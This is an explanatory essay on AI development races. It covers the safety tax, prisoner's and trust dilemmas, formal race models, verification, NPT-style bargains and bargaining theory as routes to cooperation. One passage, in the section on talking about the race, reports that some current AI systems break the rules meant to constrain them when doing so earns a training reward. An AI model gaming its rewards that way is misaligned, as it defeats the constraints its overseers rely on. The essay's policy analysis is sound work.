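# Institutions and cultural outlooks that could encourage cooperative AI development and compromise

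## Why developers race, and what could make them cooperate

A few organisations build the most capable artificial intelligence, and each has reasons to want to get ahead of the others. This becomes a race when each gains by reaching a capability first and so has a motive to spend less on safety. Since at least 2013, researchers have proposed ways to weaken that motive. Many proposals are for institutions, such as treaties, inspection agencies, joint laboratories and agreements between companies. Others aim to change outlooks, meaning the shared beliefs and loyalties that determine how much people in one country or company mind if somebody else gets there first.

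### Who is racing, and for what

Frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general AI models of their time, are mostly private companies. The best known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In China, the technology company Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nearer goal, means a system that can do most such work about as well as a person.

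Training at this level takes vast amounts of compute (chips and computing time), so few developers can compete. Governments support these companies. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, the United States has used export controls and investment restrictions to help its own firms and hold back competitors, and China and the European Union have their own industrial programmes. Firms, states and researchers each race among themselves, and a measure that eases one race may not affect the others.

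Abraham and colleagues write that the winner of the race expects to gain influence over technical standards, access to new markets, diplomatic leverage and military advantage. One estimate they cite puts the economic value of AI at 17.1 to 25.6 trillion dollars a year worldwide. Some also argue that a small lead could grow into a huge one. If AI systems can do AI research, the leader's systems help to build better systems, which do the research faster still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this prospect leads some writers to think that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate all the others.

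That last claim is much more doubtful than the commercial one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that it depends on two conditions. The jump in military capability must come too fast for rivals to catch up while it is happening, and it must defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at anyone's mercy. Sceptics doubt both conditions. Spies might steal the leader's advantage, and the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent adversary. But a government has a reason to race even if it only fears that the claim may be true.

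### The safety tax

Hurry can make AI development less safe. Rendall and colleagues assume that a powerful system is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety. A developer under pressure therefore has less time to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. It moves staff and money from safety research to capability research, and it keeps secrets, so outsiders have less chance to spot mistakes. Developers also disagree about what counts as safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone.

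The safety tax is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Roussel and colleagues similarly describe safety as "a tax on capability", because testing a model's abilities and releasing it in stages both slow the developer down. A closely related, older term is alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry quotes a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which explains that the tax matters for competition because users have a reason to choose an unaligned model if the aligned one is worse at a task.

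Nobody knows how large the tax will be for much more powerful systems. In the worst case, which markovial and Dakara call "Max Tax" on the AI Alignment Forum, making a system safe would destroy all of its usefulness. They expect a smaller tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry summarises two responses distinguished by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate, and the other is to reduce it through technical work.

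The second response could work even when a safeguard is expensive, if it can be applied selectively. The forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* considers a safeguard that makes an action a hundred times more expensive. Applying it to every action would ruin a product, but applying it only to the one action in a thousand that could cause a catastrophe would add about 10 per cent to the total cost. Somebody would have to identify those dangerous actions in advance. Still, it is far easier to ask a company with competitors to accept a 10 per cent increase, and institutions have less to do as safety becomes cheaper.

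### Two games

Game theorists study situations like this with tables of payoffs. In the table below, two developers, A and B, can each cooperate, by bearing the safety tax and keeping to an agreed pace, or defect, by hurrying. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative size matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

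| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A defects, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Trust does not help, because A would gain by hurrying even if it were certain of B's restraint.

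Only two payoffs change in a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game or stag hunt). Mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each side, and the lone defector gets 3.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to cooperate if B does, and defects only for fear that B will. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B cooperates. Cooperating brings A 4*p* on average, and defecting brings 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*. Cooperating is therefore better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, that is, when A thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. At exactly 50 per cent, the two choices are equally good.

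The threshold rises as the outcome of holding back alone gets worse. If that outcome were a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, the same calculation would give *p* ≥ 5/6, so A would want to be about 83 per cent sure that B would hold back. Two countries can both sincerely prefer restraint and still race because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends mostly on how dangerous people think hurrying is. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the extra reward a country expects from hurrying alone exceeds the shared cost of doing so, and a trust dilemma if the cost is greater. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates where the turning point lies. It assumes that a lone builder either wins the prize or causes a catastrophe, and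 that nothing changes if nobody builds. If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being attractive once the chance of catastrophe passes 50 per cent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

In the post's model, how bad it would be to lose to a rival does not affect that turning point. This is correct, so the fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But it can make trust very hard to get, as in the example above, where it raised the confidence required from 50 to 83 per cent.

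Katzke and Futerman give an example of how much can depend on a guess about the other side. In it, the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead, which it regards as equally terrible. A government that cares only about its own survival goes ahead, because that is the smaller risk. But if its estimate of the Chinese risk fell below 10 per cent, it should stop, even if the technology hadn't changed.

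Both tables leave out a good deal, including any difference between the two sides' positions. A leader with time to spare may be happy to slow down, while a follower may see cutting corners as its only chance.

### Tomasik's list and the four things a measure can change

An early attempt to list the remedies came from Brian Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, written for the Foundational Research Institute and revised until 2016. Tomasik expected governments to end up in control of AI development, or at least in close partnership with a company such as Google, and worried that hostility between them would encourage risk-taking. He drew on the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for the link between rivalry and skimping on safety. Thirteen years later companies still run the leading projects, but his remedies remain a fair outline of the field:

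- stronger international institutions, able to act against a state that defects, and in the long run some form of global governance
- better-made and better-enforced non-proliferation treaties
- better verification, so that no side has to fear that the other is secretly arming
- better theory about what causes arms races and how to avert them
- trade, democracy and other forces that have made war less likely
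- "moral tolerance and multicultural perspective", to weaken nationalism

Tomasik acknowledged that agreements to limit weapons have a mixed record. He cited the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue. But Tomasik also pointed to the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

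A remedy for racing can change the payoffs, the information each side has, each side's ability to commit, or how much each side values the other's success.

Penalties are the obvious way to change payoffs. If an international body could impose a penalty worth 3 on a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator would bring 2 instead of 5. Cooperating would bring 3, so the game would become a trust dilemma. Sharing the gains from AI improves the payoff for coming second. A smaller safety tax also changes the payoffs, and it requires no diplomacy.

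Verification lets one party check whether another is keeping an agreement. In a trust dilemma, good inspections can raise each side's confidence that the other will cooperate past the threshold, which may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, inspections alone achieve nothing. They become useful when the game repeats because, as Abraham and colleagues observe, a country can only punish a breach that it can detect.

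The ability to commit matters because a promise is easy to break. Katzke and Futerman discuss a conditional commitment, in which A binds itself to cooperate if B does. If both sides could bind themselves like this, neither could defect alone, so two of the four cells would disappear from the table. The choice would then be between 3 each and 1 each, even in the prisoner's dilemma. But it is hard to find something that binds a great power. A public statement puts its reputation at stake, but that is a weak constraint when the prize may be military supremacy.

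Tomasik's remark about tolerance concerns the fourth thing, how much each side values the other's success. He considers the extreme case and says that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in having the race. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. If each side values the other's payoff as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, a lone defection by either side is worth 5 to each, and mutual defection is worth 2 to each. Cooperation is then the best choice whatever the other side does.

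If each side gives the other's payoff half the weight of its own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 4.5, but cheating on it is still worth 5. In this game, the temptation to cheat disappears only when the weight reaches two thirds. That is a lot of goodwill to ask of rival powers, so a change of outlook will probably need support from penalties or inspections. Even perfect impartiality would not remove every reason to hurry. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that an ageing decision-maker might rush in the hope that superintelligence would extend their own life, regardless of who else was building it.

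### Talking about the race

A friend warned Tomasik that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start one sooner. He respected the concern but tentatively favoured open discussion, for three reasons. The basic idea was already in popular films. Governments cannot design verification for a technology they do not understand. And if they thought about the problem decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate before anyone panicked.

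Tomasik also questioned a standard argument against racing. Nick Bostrom had written that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either. Secrecy might slow dangerous capability work as well as safety work, and he could not say which effect was larger. This complicates the case for joint research projects, because openness between rivals may also speed up capability work.

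By late 2026, keeping quiet is no longer an option. President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration responds to proposals for regulation by warning of losing ground to competitors, even as calls for a slower pace grow. Rendall and colleagues also give technical reasons for urgency. AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, which may be the early stage of the feedback loop described above, and some current systems break the rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns a reward in training. Treaties and agencies usually take years to build, and there may not be that much time. Yet Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, though they admit they can judge only by what China says and does in public. If they are right, reassurance between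 the two countries may still work, but American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

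## Formal models of AI races

Unlike a four-cell table, formal models of AI races can represent a developer that is slightly ahead, or one that does not know whether it is. Most build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

### Capability, safety and enmity

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

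In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, the team's enmity, is how much worse it considers a rival's safe success than its own. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

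Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can overtake by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth about *s* − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader has no reason to choose less safety than Δ/*e*, because it is already winning. If it chooses more, the follower undercuts it. So the leader settles on Δ/*e*, or on complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

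A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team can gain by abandoning all precautions. If enmity between the teams (*e*) is 1, a leader with that advantage can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead, the chance falls to 60 per cent at *e* = 0.5 and to zero at *e* = 0.2. If the teams are exactly level, any enmity at all makes disaster certain, because the smallest advantage in score decides who wins.

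Armstrong and colleagues calculate an average risk by letting capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, capability matters more to winning the race than skimping on safety does. The table gives the chance of disaster at µ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
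| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, having more teams makes the race more dangerous, and less enmity between them makes it safer. Surprisingly, more information can also increase the danger. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' is careful, because it cannot tell whether cutting corners would gain it anything. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, while one that knows every team's capability takes risks if a rival is close.

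In some cases, however, more teams or more openness reduces the risk. When teams know only their own capability, a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely in a larger field. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. For two teams with µ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.2, the risk is 72 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 35 per cent if both know everything.

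Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, joint projects, shared discoveries and agreement on common aims. They are more hesitant about secrecy, which might help when enmity is high but makes it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement needs.

### Adding luck

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) accounts for luck in research by letting the state with the lower score sometimes win. If state A's score exceeds state B's by *d*, A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With *d* = 0.2, A's chance of winning is 55 per cent at *m* = 1, 73 per cent at *m* = 5 and 98 per cent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the higher score always wins.

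Decisive races are usually more dangerous because giving up some safety improves a competitor's odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily to build it and then tested it, although some of the physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

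Decisiveness (*m*) also determines whether openness helps. In one of their worked cases, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. If a tiny advantage settles the race, two states that find they are level will cut safety to a minimum. If luck plays a large part, they gain little by doing so, and openness lets weak states learn that they are too far behind for competing to be worthwhile.

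The missile race of the 1950s shows what can happen without that knowledge. Soviet leaders boasted of a large arsenal, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the Americans built missiles quickly. When they discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (private or public). They offer the cases as illustrations, and four hand-picked examples could not test the model.

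They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser also runs dangerous tests during the race, each side's precautions protect its rival as well as itself, so each side takes fewer of them. When no state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is 1, and winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, states that would have taken some risk under the original assumption choose half as much safety. Letting the loser contribute to the danger probably fits AI better, because a developer that is behind can still lose control of a system or have it stolen.

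The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that developers should disclose their capabilities while the route forward is uncertain and be more careful about disclosure near the end of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues leaned towards openness for AI, citing forecasts that human-level systems were decades away. Under the same model, a developer that now thinks the remaining steps are clear should lean away from openness.

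### Waiting until it is safer

In both of these models, developers make one choice and then the race ends. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), developers can wait. Two states learn about a technology in three steps. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Once it reaches the third step, it can deploy safely. Waiting reduces the risk of an accident but gives the rival time to win.

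In Stafford and colleagues' model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states use their most powerful versions at every stage if doing so carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster each time. Above about 20 per cent, the leader and the laggard both wait. A technical advance that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the danger, because both states would stop waiting and use their most powerful versions. Further reductions from 16 per cent do lower the danger, since both states are already taking the risk. For AI, this is a reason to ask what a partial safety result will encourage people to deploy. Stafford and colleagues note that it isn't a general argument against safety research.

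Narrowing the gap between the leader and the laggard can raise or lower the danger. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to have much chance of working, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a hostile laggard with a decent chance of success will gamble on a version it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. If this laggard catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can get the same performance at less risk.

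A third country could in principle make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader get too far ahead to be caught. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to reduce the enmity between the two sides through institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both from deploying. Their figures are best cases, because where a race could settle into several patterns of behaviour, they report the least dangerous one.

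### Penalties, promises and shared technology

Other models include institutions in the race. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, model a population of developers who copy whichever strategy has been most successful. Careless developers move faster, but a disaster may wipe out everything they have gained. If the risk of disaster is high, carelessness dies out without regulation. If it is low, society benefits from the faster development. Regulation is needed in between, where carelessness benefits the developer but harms everyone else.

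Han and his co-authors then compared remedies. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021) finds that penalties can slow careless developers but in some cases over-regulate, suppressing useful innovation. Rewards for safe developers avoid this in several scenarios. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (2022), developers can choose whether to sign a binding promise, and only those who sign and then break it face a penalty. This works better than punishing every risk-taker, which suggests using an industry code backed by sanctions.

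Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that an evolutionary model relies on natural selection to weed out unsafe developers. This is reasonable for many small companies with ordinary failures, but it works badly for a few powerful ones whose accidents harm everybody, since there may be no survivors to learn from the mistake.

In their own model, also a draft, two states do research in each period. Discoveries come at random, bring immediate benefits and sometimes cause accidents that hurt both states. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which gives its owner a lasting advantage. The leader can offer the laggard a bargain similar to the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exchanges civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build weapons. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery,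 so the gap stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently.

Whether the leader and the laggard can agree depends on the gap between them. In one example, the bargain works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, it poses too little threat for a deal to be worthwhile to the leader. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears only when the immediate benefits of AI are large enough that even a distant laggard would keep going.

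When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm to the loser in each period from 4 to 1 and changed nothing else, the bargain became impossible at every gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would now have accepted it, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to share. Caring less about a rival's victory can therefore remove the leader's reason for making a deal, whereas in the other models it never increases the danger.

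Payment alone often fails to keep the laggard out of the race. Without shared technology, the laggard falls further behind until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard foresees this and refuses the money at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

This bargain would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which shares civilian nuclear knowledge and checks that states are not making weapons. But the bargain does not stop anyone from building transformative AI. The leader continues alone, with less pressure and fewer accidents, and the laggard has agreed in advance to lose the race. Before signing, China or the United States would have to be very sure of the other's intentions, and a third country outside the bargain might also dislike it.

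### Why the models disagree about information

Armstrong and colleagues warn against teams knowing too much about each other's capabilities in a race that happens once, because a team that knows a rival's capability knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Stafford and Trager find information useful, but they mean information about a rival's conduct in a race that goes on for years. A state that can see what its rival does can punish breaches of an agreement, which keeps the agreement in place.

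Stafford and Trager add that the original result depends on teams knowing exactly what it takes to finish. As long as nobody knows how to build transformative AI, a team that learns a rival is close still can't tell how much safety to sacrifice. The decisiveness parameter in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model accounts for much of the difference between these positions, because openness is dangerous in that model only when small advantages reliably win.

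An agreement would ideally reveal whether a country is keeping its promise without revealing how good its systems are, but perfect inspection may not be necessary. Stafford and Trager modeled one case in which the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and another in which the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. In both cases, the bargain held under some conditions. For example, secret research is unattractive if transformative AI is likely to be a long way off or if accidents would be harmful. They did not test a case in which both sides lack this information, and they accept that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

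Katzke and Futerman also consider the argument of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is so rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes secrets that matter for a country's security. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to inspect than AI in general, because a project to build it would need enormous, recognisable data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. This is the weakest step in their case for verification, because commercial companies run the leading projects and could use the same data centres to serve customers and train the next system. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less compute.

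### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the premises of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care above all about their own survival. They give three reasons to argue that anyone who believes these things should be afraid of racing.

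A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a motive to attack first, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories. The sudden jump in capability that a decisive advantage requires would also leave little time to develop ways to control the AI system. If a country wins and keeps control, the few people in charge of the system have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

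If racing is this dangerous, the situation is a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

A state does better to hold back than to race when the probability that its rival will hold back is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is what the state gains by racing if the rival races too, and *b* is what it loses by racing if the rival holds back. Here *a* is 1 − 0 = 1 and *b* is 10 − 2 = 8, so any probability above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, is enough. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

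But, as in the earlier example of a trust dilemma, the required confidence rises if holding back alone is a disaster. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, and a payoff of 0 for holding back alone is hardly low enough to reflect that when racing together is worth 1. If it were −20, with the other payoffs unchanged, *a* would be 21 and the required confidence would rise to 72 per cent. They could reply that *a* is still small because a race is almost as bad as defeat, so joining it would not rescue the state. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely developers are to lose control of a superintelligent system. A government that thinks control is easy has much more to gain by racing when its rival does, and would demand much better inspections before it held back.

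The same calculation helps to explain a list by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who studied competition between companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- high trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate
- shared upside, a large benefit from mutual cooperation
- low exposure, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
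- low advantage, a small gain for one that defects alone
- shared downside, a heavy cost to everybody if all defect

High trust raises the probability itself. Low exposure and shared downside reduce *a*, while shared upside and low advantage increase *b*, so all four lower the trust a company needs. Several of these factors can change without anyone becoming more trusting. For example, a company that can pause for a month without losing its customers has low exposure.

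Katzke and Futerman's argument can persuade only those who accept its premises. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring military supremacy has less reason to race for it, but may still hurry for commercial reasons, and the game between companies may be different. The argument also assumes that governments want security. A ruler who wants to dominate other countries might prefer to race even if a rival were certain to hold back. Mutual understanding of the danger, which Katzke and Futerman suggest might make enforcement largely unnecessary, would not be enough to stop such a ruler.

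### Does a lead buy safety?

Advocates of a fast American programme often argue that a large lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. The formula Δ/*e* supports this argument, since at maximum enmity, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the chance of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent.

The follower in that model can only cut its own precautions, whereas a real one can also steal or attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that espionage may wipe out the lead, and that security good enough to prevent it gives the rival more reason to use force. On their account, the United States avoids a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what it is building, cannot see how far it has got, or think they have a good chance of winning the race, in which case the race is too close to leave time for safety. This shows that a large lead is dangerous to hold, but not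 how dangerous, since a rival might well decide that attacking a nuclear power is the greater risk and do nothing.

Even without an attack, a moderate lead can be worse than none. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a frustrated laggard gambles because it is behind, and the leader may then deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Only a lead large enough to leave the laggard no hope of winning removes this problem. Even then, a laggard that cannot tell how far behind it is may keep gambling, as the Americans did in the missile race.

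The leader also has to use its lead to improve safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it will, because a team that is certain to win gains nothing by going faster. But a company with investors and paying customers benefits from speed even when no competitor is close. A lead is therefore most useful when the leader has committed to using it for safety and its rival has been given a reason not to take dangerous risks to catch up.

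### Unmeasured quantities

Nobody has measured Δ, *e*, µ or *m* for any real AI race. Researchers have no agreed unit for subtracting a company's safety precautions from its capability, and no survey has established whether the enmity between Washington and Beijing is 0.5 or 0.9. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness from how confidently governments and scientists talk about coming progress, but this is a poor guide when they have reasons to exaggerate. Stafford and Trager leave open how a treaty would count units of research. The percentages in these models are therefore not forecasts, and small changes in the unmeasured quantities can reverse the advice drawn from them about secrecy, leads and safety research.

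Newer models, such as those in Abraham and colleagues (2025) and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), have fewer parameters but the same difficulty. Their results depend on how much harm rushing would do, which people disagree about more than anything in the mathematics.

The models agree most on the benefits of reducing enmity between developers, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Stafford and colleagues all treat dislike of a rival's success as the reason developers cut corners, so reducing that dislike is almost certain to help in their models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this through joint projects and shared discoveries, while Stafford and colleagues suggest institutions that build trust. All three models treat enmity as a fixed number, so they cannot show whether such measures would reduce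 it or how long that would take.

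## Bargaining theory and the sharing of AI's gains

Rivals can bargain without first becoming less hostile, which can take great powers decades. Even if two rivals still dislike each other's aims, both can prefer dividing the future to fighting over it, as long as fighting would cause losses or they want somewhat different things.

### Gains from compromise

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that requires eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so its expected value is 50.

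But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites, so the welfarists could offer to remove only the 60 per cent of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that both sides would find this about 60 per cent as good as victory, which is better than a gamble with an expected value of 50 per cent.

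In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) studies the same kind of exchange between individuals. He defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. The trade can be worthwhile to both even if both are overconfident. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the original pair of gifts as worth $500 to their cause, and should still agree to the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their campaign. AI developers who spend heavily to overtake each other are in a similar position to the extent that their efforts cancel out.

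Moral trade is rare, however. Ord describes Repledge, a website set up before the 2012 American election to let Republican and Democratic donors cancel out their gifts in this way. It closed before completing any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law. Vote-swapping sites did better in 2000 and 2004, attracting thousands of offers.

### A worked example

A race to build advanced AI adds a reason to compromise that Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists did not have, because the race may destroy what both sides want. Suppose that two sides, A and B, each value control of the whole future at 1 and a catastrophe at 0, and that neither gets anything from the other's share. Racing has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, A wins 60 per cent of the time. The expected value of racing is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for A and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for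 B.

An agreement to slow down cuts the risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent, and the two sides split the result 60/40.

| | Risk of catastrophe | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, with A 60% likely to win | 30% | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Agreement, split 60/40 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Race, with A 80% likely to win | 30% | 0.56 | 0.14 |

Both gain from the agreement, and they would gain even if their values had nothing in common. Any other split that gives A more than 47 per cent and B more than 31 per cent would also leave both better off than racing.

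Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls the set of deals that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. In his example, two states can divide $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split between $31 and $69. He shows that such a range always exists if war is costly, the stakes are divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

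The two sides must still agree on a split within this range. Tomasik suggests dividing according to each side's chance of winning, which gives 60/40 here. A standard alternative, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. That would give A about 58 per cent, and each side would gain exactly 0.10 over racing.

Now suppose that after signing, A makes a breakthrough that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent. Racing is now worth 0.56 to A, and keeping its promise is worth 0.54, so A breaks the deal and the risk of catastrophe goes back up to 30 per cent.

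### Why rational rivals fail to agree

Fearon asks why states ever fight if both sides can do better by agreeing. He considers three answers: private information, inability to commit and indivisible stakes.

**Private information.** Suppose that A believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, while B puts its own chance at 60 per cent. A wants at least 0.56 and B wants at least 0.42, for a total of 0.98, but the agreement has only 0.90 to divide. The two estimates cannot both be right. Comparing evidence could correct them, but Fearon points out that each side has a motive to exaggerate, because the side that seems stronger gets the larger share. A side can also lose some of its advantage by proving that it has one. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, and one historian cited by Fearon thinks that Japan's deliberate secrecy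 may have contributed to this. An AI developer has the same difficulty if it can prove its lead only by showing a rival how its system works.

**Inability to commit** can prevent a deal even without deception, as with A's breakthrough. If both sides saw it coming, they could have signed a 65/35 split, which gives A 0.585 and B 0.315, better for both than racing either before or after the breakthrough. But no fixed split would work if A's chance of winning were going to rise to 90 per cent. A would eventually race unless it got at least 70 per cent of the future, and B would rather race at once than sign for the remaining 30.

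B does worse in Fearon's own model, because the stronger side can take more and dare the weaker one to fight. Once A's chance has reached 80 per cent, B can expect only 0.14 from racing, so A could demand up to 84 per cent of the future and B would still do better to accept. If B foresees this, it races now, while racing is still worth 0.28. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

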